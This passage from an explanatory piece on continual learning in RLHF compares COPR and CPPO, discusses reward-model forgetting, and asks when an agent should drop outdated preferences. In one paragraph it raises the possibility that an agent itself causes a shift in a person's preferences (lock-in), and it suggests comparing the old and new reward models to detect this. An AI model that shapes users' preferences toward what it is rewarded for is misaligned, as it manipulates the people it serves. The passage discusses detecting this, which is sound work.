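| RLHF, retrained on all data | 0.786 | – |

COPR came within a point of full retraining. CPPO did worse than DPO with replay. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to CPPO's reward model, because the method that protected it against forgetting works less well when tasks differ more. An agent that learns from people therefore has two networks that can forget, the reward model and the policy. If the reward model forgets, a policy trained on it will learn its mistakes.

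Both experiments changed the subject or type of task, and neither had people reverse a judgment. COPR's stored targets would probably make such a reversal harder to learn, because they record the old ranking as the right one for that prompt.

### When forgetting is wanted

Zhang and colleagues motivate CPPO with the COVID-19 pandemic, during which government policies and public attitudes changed from stage to stage. A model that still gave the first stage's advice in the last stage would be out of date. The usual measures of forgetting would still give it a high mark, because they score old tasks by the old standard.

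An agent should stop acting on an old preference if the person has freely withdrawn it, if it rested on a mistake, or if the facts behind it have changed. There is more reason to keep the preference if it belongs to another user, if it is likely to return, or if the agent may have caused the change. In that last case, developers can score the agent's current behavior with both the old and new reward models. If the new model gives high scores to much that the old one would have scored low, they have a reason to find out how the person's mind changed. Deleting the old model would make lock-in harder to notice.

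An agent can forget a preference without forgetting the skills it learned to satisfy it. If Alice goes back to fast food, her assistant should still be able to find a restaurant that serves salad. A developer would therefore have to lift any protection against forgetting, but only for the prompts on which people have changed their minds.

Tests require the same division between prompts on which people's judgments have changed and all other prompts. The agent should follow the new judgments where they apply, without performing worse elsewhere. If people reversed their judgment on a fifth of the old prompts, an agent that remembered every old judgment perfectly would be right on only 80% of those prompts overall.
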